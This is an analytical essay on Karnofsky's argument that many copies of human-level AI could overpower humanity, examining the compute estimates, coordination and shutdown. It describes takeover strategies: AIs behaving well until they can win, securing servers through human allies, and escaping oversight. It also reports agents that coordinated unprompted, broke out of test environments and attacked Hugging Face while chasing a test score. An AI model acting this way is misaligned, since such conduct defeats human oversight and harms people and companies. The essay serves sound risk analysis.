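# Arguing AI takeover risk without superintelligence: Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined"

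## What Karnofsky claimed and why he set superintelligence aside

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. The best-known arguments that this could happen start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who had spent most of his career in philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. His argument, called the numbers argument here, is that AI systems no more capable than people could also overpower humanity, because their owners could make so many copies that the AIs rivalled humanity in numbers and resources.

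In 2007 Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation. In 2014 he co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is among the largest funders of work on AI risk, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined another AI company, Anthropic, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its models (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*).

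Karnofsky acknowledges that his marriage is a conflict of interest. His disclosure appears at the start of *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The podcast also discloses there that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. In a later interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky called himself "not exactly a neutral party" on whether Anthropic does good. The conflict matters most for judgements of that kind and less for the numbers argument, whose steps a reader can check without trusting him.

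Karnofsky began as a critic, explaining in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a small charity devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He summarised its case as the claim that a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way would reshape the world to suit its goals, and that people would be unable to stop it because of its superior intelligence. He found the institute's argument for its work "both wrong and poorly argued". He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even for a machine that its designers had carefully built to share human values. He also thought the institute had neglected the possibility of AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and leaves the driver to choose. He complained that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut properly.

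Ten years later, Karnofsky made a case for the danger himself. The 2022 post opens his series *Implications of The Most Important Century*. An earlier series, *The "most important century"*, had argued that AI able to automate science and technology would more likely than not arrive this century. The new series turned to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Its second part, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, discusses how training by trial and error might produce such goals.

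Karnofsky separated the question of whether AI could defeat humanity from whether it would try, and his first post covers only the former. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow them, and to think through what would follow. Before he turns to motive, he argues that anyone who accepts that AI could win should already be worried, because few things on Earth could end civilisation if they "tried". This is a view about where the burden of proof lies, and it gives a reason to look hard at whether AI would attack, but it leaves that question open.

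### The superpowers he left out

Karnofsky set aside the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8*, her summary of the chapter for a reading group, that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence explodes. It plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. Grace also quotes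 an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the machine's relation to us with that of a human to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

### The argument in five premises

Karnofsky did not number his steps. Put in order, they come to this:

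1. Someone builds human-level AI, by which he means a system that can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do".
2. Its developer can run it in hundreds of millions of copies, and more later, as the copies earn money to pay for hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.
3. The copies coordinate with each other against humans.
4. They secure themselves against shutdown, for instance on servers that human allies rent for them.
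5. Human-like skill, with numbers and resources comparable to humanity's, is enough to win.

If all five hold, AI could defeat humanity. Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so it does not require extinction. He told Wiblin in 2023 that he found it unclear whether AIs that took over would kill everybody, since they might have to give up very little to let people live well on one planet.

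The premises have very unequal support. Karnofsky carries the first over from his earlier series. For the second he offers a calculation that draws on biological anchors, a framework that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used in 2020 to estimate how much computing transformative AI would need. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method compares the AI with biological quantities such as the brain's own computation. Karnofsky's calculation depends on the gap between the computing a developer uses once to train a model and the computing each copy uses while it runs. Both are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s means operations per second.

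Karnofsky stipulates the third premise. He gives examples of how the fourth might come true, but calls them speculative. He supports the fifth mainly with an analogy to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He says we should worry about them, and so we should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

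Karnofsky's AIs would persuade people to help them, make money on financial markets, break into computers and design weapons, much as Bostrom's single AI would. Their ability to do so comes from the number of capable AIs working at once, whereas Bostrom's AI can do these things because it is cleverer than everyone else.

### His reasons, in 2022 and in 2023

In 2022, Karnofsky only partly explained why he argued without relying on superintelligence. He wrote that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, and that when they hear AI is dangerous, they think of humans misusing it. He wrote, "I'm going to try to make this idea feel more serious and real." But "this idea" refers to misaligned AI in general, and the sentence introduces the whole series, so it doesn't specifically explain why he set superintelligence aside.

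There is better evidence further down the Cold Takes post, where Karnofsky calls the argument from superintelligence the "standard" one, guesses that it will already have convinced many readers, and tells them they may skip the next part. He then adds that the danger does not rely on superintelligence. Based on the 2022 text alone, the numbers argument is a second argument for people not persuaded by the first, and he does not say that the first puts anyone off.

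In a 2023 interview, a year after the post, Wiblin observed that some people doubt the superintelligence story because they expect declining returns to being smarter, or because they think the world is too unpredictable for even a brilliant plan to work. Karnofsky agreed that there was a lot of room for debate about what "much smarter than human" would mean, and said that people get lost in it. He said listeners who are sceptical of the idea should forget about it, because "you can make the entire case for being extremely concerned about AI" on the assumption that AI will never be smarter than a human. Worries about superintelligence might be sound, he added, but they are not always necessary and they "can sideline people". This reasoning fits the post well, and he may have had it in mind when he wrote it, but he made these remarks after another year of arguing about AI in public.

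Wiblin replied that it was a shame the "sheer numbers argument" had hardly been made. He said the superintelligence story had dominated the media and that many people "get off the boat" when they hear it, and he partly blamed himself and others who had tried to raise the alarm. Wiblin discusses the subject for a living, but this was his impression, and he cited no survey. Karnofsky had called his own point "unoriginal" in 2022 and thanked the researcher Carl Shulman for discussing it with him. Both men could be right if specialists had known the argument for years but seldom made it to anyone else.

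"The entire case" is a strong phrase, though, because in the same interview Karnofsky said that his case also depends on explosively fast progress. If the world spent a decade with AI not quite as capable as humans, then a decade with AI about as capable, then another with AI a little more capable, he "wouldn't really be that worried", because people could adapt as they went. He fears instead that AIs doing the work of AI researchers might make AI twice as efficient, which would allow twice as many AIs to run on the same hardware, which might double the efficiency again. Even without superintelligence, then, a sceptic would have to accept a large claim about how fast the number of AIs and the technology would grow.

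### How capable is "human-level"?

Karnofsky's label covers several levels of skill. His definition describes a person working remotely from a computer, who might be a bookkeeper. He then says each copy might have the skills of "unusually highly paid humans", such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. In the later interview, he describes the AI as being "as capable as the most capable humans".

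Part of this slide is already in the definition. "Anything a human working remotely could do" may mean anything an ordinary person could do, or anything that at least one person could do. On the second reading, one system can do the jobs of a trader, a virologist and a lawyer. No human has that range, even if the system never beats the best human at any single task, so "no smarter than a person" is a little misleading even before anyone copies the system.

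Karnofsky could fairly reply that a copy of an expert model costs no more to run than a copy of a mediocre model of the same size. A developer who has trained one excellent AI trader can run millions of copies of it, whereas human societies have to educate each trader separately, over decades.

This rescues the step from ordinary workers to experts, but it also changes the comparison. Because top scientists are a tiny fraction of humanity, a population of AIs made up entirely of top scientists could be much smaller than humanity and still contain far more of them. Someone who has granted only that AI might one day do an ordinary office job has not granted that it could match top scientists, and the later premises depend on that at least in part. Breaking into computers may take no special gift, since Karnofsky's impression is that reasonably competent people can find plenty of security holes,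 but inventing weapons good enough to overpower the world's armies takes specialists. We think the argument is best read as being about AIs that match the leading human experts in every field that matters, and anyone presenting it to a sceptic should say so at the start.

### A superintelligence made of many minds

Karnofsky may also not have left superintelligence behind. Bostrom recognises three forms of it, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds and improves as more are added or they are better organised. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, takes its definition from Bostrom and requires the whole system to vastly outstrip any current cognitive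 system across many very general domains. Its members can be quite ordinary. In a passage that Rufus Pollock quotes in his notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a very large body of efficiently coordinated knowledge workers who together can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. If they are good enough at it, he says, their organisation is a collective superintelligence.

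That is close to a description of Karnofsky's AIs. Hundreds of millions of experts acting together would far outperform any company, army or university. It is less clear whether they would outperform humanity as a whole, if humanity counts as a cognitive system. Much also depends on their coordination, because without it they are just a very large workforce. Karnofsky assumes that they coordinate. Bostrom expected copies to be good at this because identical programs with a common goal, which he calls a "copy clan", would avoid the conflicting aims that hamper large groups of people. If the AIs became better at research or hacking than everyone else combined, they would also have superpowers in Bostrom's sense, since he measures those against the rest of civilisation.

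"Without superintelligence" is too strong a description of the argument. Karnofsky avoids only the claim that any individual AI surpasses people. That is still useful, because someone who thinks that intelligence has diminishing returns, or that "vastly smarter" has no definite meaning, can still follow his argument to its conclusion.

Setting superintelligence aside does not answer doubts about what large groups can achieve. Bostrom thought that a loosely integrated collective might fail at problems that do not break down into steps its members can check separately, and he suggested that these might include some kinds of strategic thinking. Grace points out that ten people looking for a fact on the internet will find it only a bit sooner than one. In the discussion under her summary, a participant reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude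 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a thousand times as many researchers would produce much less than a thousand times as many discoveries.

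## How many copies could be run

Karnofsky divides one number by another to estimate that hundreds of millions of copies could each run for about a year. Most of the dispute is about those two numbers.

### One training run's worth of work

Karnofsky supposes that training the AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. He then asks what the developer could do with the same amount of computing again:

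10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds of work

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for one year each.

Karnofsky's comparisons are accurate. About 65 per cent of the world's 7.9 billion people were of working age, or roughly 5 billion, and 300 million copies would equal 6 per cent of that, within his range of 5 to 10 per cent. The United States has a little over two million active and reserve military personnel, so the copies would outnumber them by about 150 to one, consistent with his claim of "over 100x".

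If anything, Karnofsky undercounts, because a copy can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. In hours worked, 317 million copies would match 1.3 billion full-time workers, or a quarter of the working-age population.

The phrase "for a year" also rests on an unstated assumption, because 10^30 FLOP is a total, not a rate. If the developer's chips performed that much computation in 100 days, they could run over a billion copies at once, for as long as the developer kept using them for that purpose.

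However, chips do less arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one, because they spend more of their time moving data in and out of memory. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about superhuman AI, puts chips at about 35 per cent of their theoretical maximum in the first phase of training. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, assumed 5 to 30 per cent for running models. At 5 per cent, a developer that switched its chips from training to running models would get a seventh as many copies as it would if the chips stayed at 35 per cent.

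### Where the two numbers come from

Karnofsky took both inputs from Cotra's biological anchors framework, but moved them away from her central estimates so that human-level AI would arrive fairly early, around 2036. His figure for the computing needed to run the AI is a tenth of her central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times her central projection of the computing available for a training run in 2036. It is also near the 30th percentile of what she thought training might need under her "short horizon" anchor, which supposes that the AI can learn from tasks lasting only seconds or minutes. He adds that Cotra meant her framework as a bounding exercise, and that he treats it as a forecast of one system from one training run only for simplicity.

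Karnofsky says Cotra's central estimates would strengthen his point, even though a tenfold higher running cost alone would cut the copies to 30 million. Roughly, Cotra estimates training cost by multiplying the cost of running the model for one second by the number of seconds of practice it needs. The ratio of training cost to running cost is therefore the amount of practice, so a developer that can pay for 300 million years of practice can also pay for 300 million years of work. On her central assumptions, some of the practice tasks take much longer, so training cost rises by more than running cost does, and the number of copies goes up. The AI also arrives later, which is why Karnofsky did not use those assumptions.

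This gives a way to check his ratio without any comparison to brains. One reader of the post did so for language models, which train mostly on text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and running takes about 2. The computing for one training run can therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. Denain and his co-authors put human thought at 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. At that speed, 10^16 seconds of work is 8 × 10^16 tokens, so the developer would have needed about 3 × 10^16 tokens of training data.

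That is an enormous amount of data. The reader guessed that developers could find at most 1,000 times more text than the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A developer who reached that limit and used the rest of its 10^30 FLOP on a bigger model would have a system that took a hundred times more compute to run, and could run about 3 million copies. Developers can get around the limit by having the AI practise on problems and simulations, which can supply data without such a limit. The reader gave that a modest chance of making a big difference, but AI companies now train their models heavily by trial and error.

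### How the population could grow

Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point that two feedback loops could raise. In the first, the copies earn money that pays for more copies, which he thinks could quickly produce billions of AIs. In the second, which he described to Wiblin, AIs do the research that improves efficiency.

Companies already spend enough on computing to make the first loop plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

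But a company can buy chips away from other users much faster than manufacturers can make new ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If they had rented all the rest, their capacity would have grown three- to fivefold, and any further growth would have depended on new chips being made. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A company with expert-level AIs could outbid other customers for chips, but it would pay rising prices.

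The second loop doesn't need new chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, partly because smaller models have replaced large ones that perform equally well. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's chips could support 4.6 times as much work by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, as a year earlier. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of computing could support nearly twice as much work.

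These gains show that there was plenty of waste to remove, but human researchers have directed most of the work so far, so we can't infer that the loop would accelerate once AIs did the research. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. If he is right, the loop could run much more slowly than the number of researchers suggests.

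### Could the developer afford it?

Karnofsky's division assumes that the developer can spend as much on running copies as it spent on training. In the EA Forum discussion, a reader asked what would happen if training had used 99 per cent of the budget. On Karnofsky's figures, the remaining 1 per cent would pay for about 3 million copies.

Karnofsky conceded that training the first such model might take all its developer's money. But he pointed out that the developer would have raised that money for a speculative project, and thought at least as much again would probably be available once the project had worked. He also expected computing to keep getting cheaper, so that someone would soon have twice what training required.

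This is a good answer for a company that can raise money or that owns its chips, which it still has when training ends. Companies also don't use all their computing for training. Denain and his co-authors estimated that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing to run models. Still, the second half of the answer involves a delay, and Karnofsky has said he would worry much less if people had time to adapt.

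*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum post by a self-described non-specialist that works through Karnofsky's argument, calculates that 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Cotra had assumed that the most anyone would pay for a training run would rise to about $100 billion by 2040, so computing would have to become a hundred times cheaper to fit that budget. The post says a government would probably be paying, which could make the government the developer.

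### What if each copy is expensive?

Running costs are the weaker of the two inputs. Since 2024, companies have sold reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One commenter argued that Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if the first human-level AIs cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 did on its high setting, about $3,000 a task. Another replied that running a huge number of copies in parallel is also a way of using more computing on a problem, so the two scenarios may not differ much.

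Karnofsky made a similar point in a footnote, saying that a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model, but that their total output should be at least as high. This holds if the larger model is better than a human expert. If it needs the extra computing just to match one expert, the developer can run the equivalent of fewer experts. The table keeps his 10^30 FLOP and raises only the computing needed to run each copy.

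| Running cost of one copy | Copies for a year | Share of the world's working-age people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Karnofsky) | 300 million | 6% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 30 million | 0.6% |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 3 million | 0.06% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 300,000 | 0.006% |

In the bottom row, there are far fewer AIs than humans. But Denain and his co-authors put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even 300,000 expert AIs would be thirty times as many. That might be enough to start the efficiency loop, if AI research can make use of that many. Running costs could also fall. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of 13 each year, a thousandfold excess in cost would disappear in under three years. High running costs are therefore a stronger argument against a sudden population of hundreds of millions than against an eventual one. During those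 three years, however, rival companies and governments could build their own AIs.

### Finding work for them

A company that could afford 300 million AI workers would still have to find work for them. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* asks what a manager at a commodity trading firm would do with a million new staff. Somebody would have to write their job descriptions, arrange them in a hierarchy, and keep them from getting in one another's way. Inventions also take time to produce income. A new drug needs clinical trials and regulatory approval, and most physical products go through several rounds of design and manufacture, while competitors lobby to hold the company back.

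The author suggests some ways this difficulty might be overcome. More capable AIs could supervise the others, companies would have years to prepare, and scientific research may be easier to split into separate pieces than other office work. The difficulty mostly affects the first growth loop, which needs the AIs to earn money in human markets. It matters less for AIs researching their own efficiency, because they need no customers.

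Rivalry between states might determine what the AIs do before markets do. The author expects the United States and China to race for human-level AI. The winner, unsure how long its lead would last, would then put its AIs to work on weapons, surveillance, mining and the control of territory. Both sides might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need a base that is safe from shutdown, and such a site would give them one they didn't have to build.

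In places the author puts the fleet at 10^6 to 10^7 AIs, while Karnofsky estimates about 3 × 10^8. His number would make the management problem 30 to 300 times larger. But the author also finds a takeover plausible and doesn't think it depends on having so many copies. If that is right, the lower rows of the table weaken Karnofsky's argument more than his conclusion.

### The 2022 inputs four years later

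Training runs have grown faster than Karnofsky's argument required. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that such runs grow about fivefold a year. Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 FLOP is 2,000 times larger. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at that pace somebody would reach his figure in about 2030, six years before his date.

If developers reach human-level AI before 2030, they will have used less computing to train it than Karnofsky assumed, and that computing could then run fewer copies. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a leading company whose training runs reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2027. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing each copy needs, that would be enough to run about 6 million copies for a year.

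Karnofsky's estimate that running an AI takes 10^14 FLOP for each second of human work looks reasonable, and perhaps too high. Denain and his co-authors estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. It needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. These figures imply between 3 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second of work, so Karnofsky's estimate is near the high end. But GPT-5 could do only some of what a remote worker does, and an AI that could do everything might need more compute.

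The three researchers used the same figures to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. They estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the tokens in a person's daily thinking gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Karnofsky's method, applied to the computing OpenAI then used to run models, gives a little over a million, so his approach doesn't inflate the count.

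*AI 2027* has fewer but faster AIs. In its *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 300,000 copies as researchers in early 2027, rising to 600,000 by the end of the year. Each copy thinks roughly 20 times as fast as a person, so the first 300,000 would do as much thinking as about 6 million people. If the company used all its chips this way, its copies would do the thinking of about 100 million people. Running copies faster reduces their total output. On 1,000 of the chips that the forecast describes, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second with a fifteenth of the total output. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

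The most recent estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers the whole world. It starts from the memory chips that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many AI processors they can make. It calculates that the resulting hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Even 171 million is below the 300 million that Karnofsky gave for a single developer. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept their 2025 share of the world's computing, together they could run between 7 and 50 million agents on the best models.

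## Whether numbers would be enough to win

Karnofsky supports his last premise mainly with a thought experiment in which a huge population of skilled humans on another planet attacks us using only the internet. It is a good answer to the common objection that software can't hurt anybody. The attackers can't touch anything on Earth either, but with only human intelligence they could hire people who can, trade on financial markets, do research and operate machines remotely.

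But the thought experiment also gives the attackers two advantages that AIs would have to gain for themselves. They already agree on whom to fight, and they live where nobody on Earth can reach them. AIs run on machines that people own, in buildings that people can enter and cut the power to. People also decide how to train AIs, and can test them in invented situations and use other AIs to monitor them. In some respects AIs would be better placed than the attackers, because companies would already have put them to work and might have given them passwords, code to write and perhaps weapons to operate. The analogy gives some reason to accept premise 5 if premises 3 and 4 are true, but it can't support those two, because it assumes them.

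### Would the AIs act together?

Karnofsky asks readers to grant that AIs would conspire. In a footnote he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other, which explains how they might conspire but not why. One reader asked him why AIs that companies had developed for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's. Another suggested that if powerful AIs pursued their goals single-mindedly, even a very small difference between two of them might end their cooperation.

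Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the scope of his post and that he didn't think it had a clear answer. If developers made all AIs in very similar ways, he thought, the AIs would probably be more like each other than like people, and it was fairly likely that they would share many goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. He also said he would feel "extremely nervous" if humanity were protected mainly by disagreement among AIs that each wanted to defeat it.

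Similar AIs could still have conflicting goals. They would compete if training left each one wanting a high score for itself, but they would be natural allies if it left them all wanting the world to be a certain way. Karnofsky's calculation concerns copies of one model, and a common goal is more plausible among those than among AIs from rival companies. As one commenter pointed out, AIs with different goals might also form an alliance because each expected to gain from it, as people often do.

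Another commenter expected companies to oversee their AIs effectively, largely by using other AIs, and so thought a united revolt unlikely. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take such powerful methods of control for granted. The commenter replied that the argument didn't depend on them, because the AIs would still have to trust each other, and anything that helped them verify one another's intentions would probably help people do the same. If AIs plot by email, for example, an investigator can read the mailbox, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Copies of a single model might trust each other without verification, by assuming that the others reason as they do, but their developer could run one more copy and study its reasoning.

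Karnofsky also relies on coordination to answer the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, none of their AIs could bring down civilisation because the rest would stop it. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs against those of humans. That is the right comparison only if the AIs are all on one side. Suppose ten developers run equally large fleets of AIs. If one fleet rebels and the other nine stay loyal, the rebels face humanity and nine times their own number of AIs. If all ten rebel, humanity has no AIs on its side. The total number of AIs is the same in both cases, so it can't alone determine who wins.

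Even a divided population of AIs might be bad for people. One commenter compared a war between AIs to human wars, which may sometimes benefit animals but leave humans with most of the power to shape the world.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers investigated, including Ajeya Cotra, who devised biological anchors and now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She reported that agents often helped the group when they had nothing to gain, and that some accepted failing their own tasks. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months AIs would probably be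 able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. She didn't predict a takeover by then, but she thought such an operation could grow into one as the company handed more of its work to AI.

However, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents were trying to ace an internal test, not overthrow anyone. They all worked for one company on similar tasks, so they had common interests that AIs from rival companies might lack. People also stopped them. The evidence has gaps too, because the investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators didn't believe this agent had deceived them, but had no way to confirm this. The incident is strong evidence that AIs can organise themselves without instructions, but much weaker evidence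 that they would unite against humanity.

### Could people shut them down?

An obvious reply to Karnofsky is that people could turn off the servers. He considers two situations in an appendix.

In the first scenario, people use AI everywhere because it is profitable. AIs help to run companies, and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. Hostile AIs mostly behave well and wait while people make more of them. If their intentions became obvious too early, people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need a base of their own, which they might get through human allies, by secretly using a company's servers, or by making a deal with a government. Karnofsky thinks people might hesitate to attack such a base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

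In the second situation, people are cautious and give human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways more dangerous. The rest would be what Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who could rent enough of it could run a great many AIs. A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, find some human helpers and grow from there, with little competition for servers.

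An argument from numbers doesn't fit the second case well, because that case starts with one AI, no more capable than a human expert, which has to escape, hide and multiply before numbers can help it. In the first case the AIs have the numbers from the start, but people also have any AIs that stay loyal to them, so the outcome again depends on coordination.

A commenter pointed out that waiting is also risky for a hostile AI, because people go on building other AIs while it lies low, and a later one with different goals might defeat it. This gives the first AI a reason to act before it is ready, when people have a better chance of catching it. That reason disappears if the newer AIs join the conspiracy.

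Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs, but doubts that they could stop a takeover in time. He compares a takeover to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win. A commenter replied that humans could start fighting just as suddenly, and that they would have a common reason to resist because a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, whereas a civil war divides them. The commenter didn't consider this a strong objection, since humanity has often failed to coordinate on global problems.

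That doubt seems justified. Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, but a company that switches off its AIs because of an ambiguous sign loses money at once, while its competitors carry on. According to Axios, OpenAI has said that its staff saw agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. A sudden uprising can still fail. Another commenter compared the AIs to slaves, noted that slave revolts have historically failed, and expected people to take "fairly obvious precautions", but people would have to take them while the AIs were still behaving well and earning money.

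### Would human-like skill be enough?

In late 2022 Katja Grace published a list of gaps in the usual case for AI risk. One is that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in modern America, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he inherits what millions of other people discovered and belongs to a society that coordinates well. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the project. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a single machine somewhat smarter than a person to out-invent a whole society.

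This is a good objection to the idea that a lone, moderately superhuman AI could take over, but it supports the argument from numbers. If new weapons come from large organised groups, a developer with 300 million expert AIs would have the staff of 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace says her point doesn't rule out great progress by a set of AIs that are together more capable than a large number of people. She thinks the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total. They probably couldn't take over if they did slightly more than one von Neumann, but they probably could if they did as much as a million modern civilisations.

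The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and finds this more plausible than a single AI that outthinks everyone. He also argues that powerful people owe their position mostly to the authority and trust that make others work with them. AIs that cooperated with each other would need less of that authority and trust than a politician does, though they would still need people for much physical work.

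Grace has another argument that does apply to Karnofsky's AIs. What a modern person can do depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and people may refuse to treat AIs this way. Human owners would probably keep what the AIs earned and sell what the AIs discovered, so the AIs would have no money of their own and no better technology than everyone else. Karnofsky writes that AIs could come to "out-number and out-resource humans", but they could do the first without the second. Three hundred million AI workers who owned nothing would have to steal resources, or persuade people to hand them over, before they had any to fight with.

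She also asks why the usual case for AI risk wouldn't prove that corporations will destroy the world, since they too are powerful, pursue goals, and don't fully share human values. This challenges the numbers argument because a corporation is a large group of skilled people. Karnofsky could reply that the first fleet of AIs he describes would be more than 1,000 times as large as the workforce of Google or Intel, and that a corporation has to rely on human employees, who would be among the people it defeated.

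In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that talk of intelligence obscures this. The worry about AI, as they describe it, is that greater capability will give AIs more power, and that humans will lose control as a result. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but think people can prevent this from giving AIs more power. A company can give an AI access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and stop it automatically if it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

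Their objection applies to Karnofsky's argument as much as to Bostrom's. They say it makes no difference whether the capabilities are humanlike or superhuman, and a hundred million experts with no access to anything would have little power. But large numbers do make control harder. If the leading AI companies had about 10,000 staff between them, as one estimate put it, each employee would have to supervise 30,000 of Karnofsky's 300 million AIs. Other AIs would have to do most of the supervising, which works only if they don't side with the AIs they supervise.

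Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. That would discourage companies from using AIs that misbehave openly, but the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario behave well until they think they can win. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which would make allies harder to recruit. A large population of AIs could partly make up for this by approaching more people or by offering them something they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay excludes military AI, which is a large gap when the question is who would win a conflict.

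In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It expects the resulting models to be so capable that such calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter. This may be right, but the reply relies on superintelligence, so people arguing for takeover risk without superintelligence can't use it. They would have to show that AIs of roughly human ability could get around the controls. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for this, since the agents weren't superintelligent and still got out of the environment meant to contain them.

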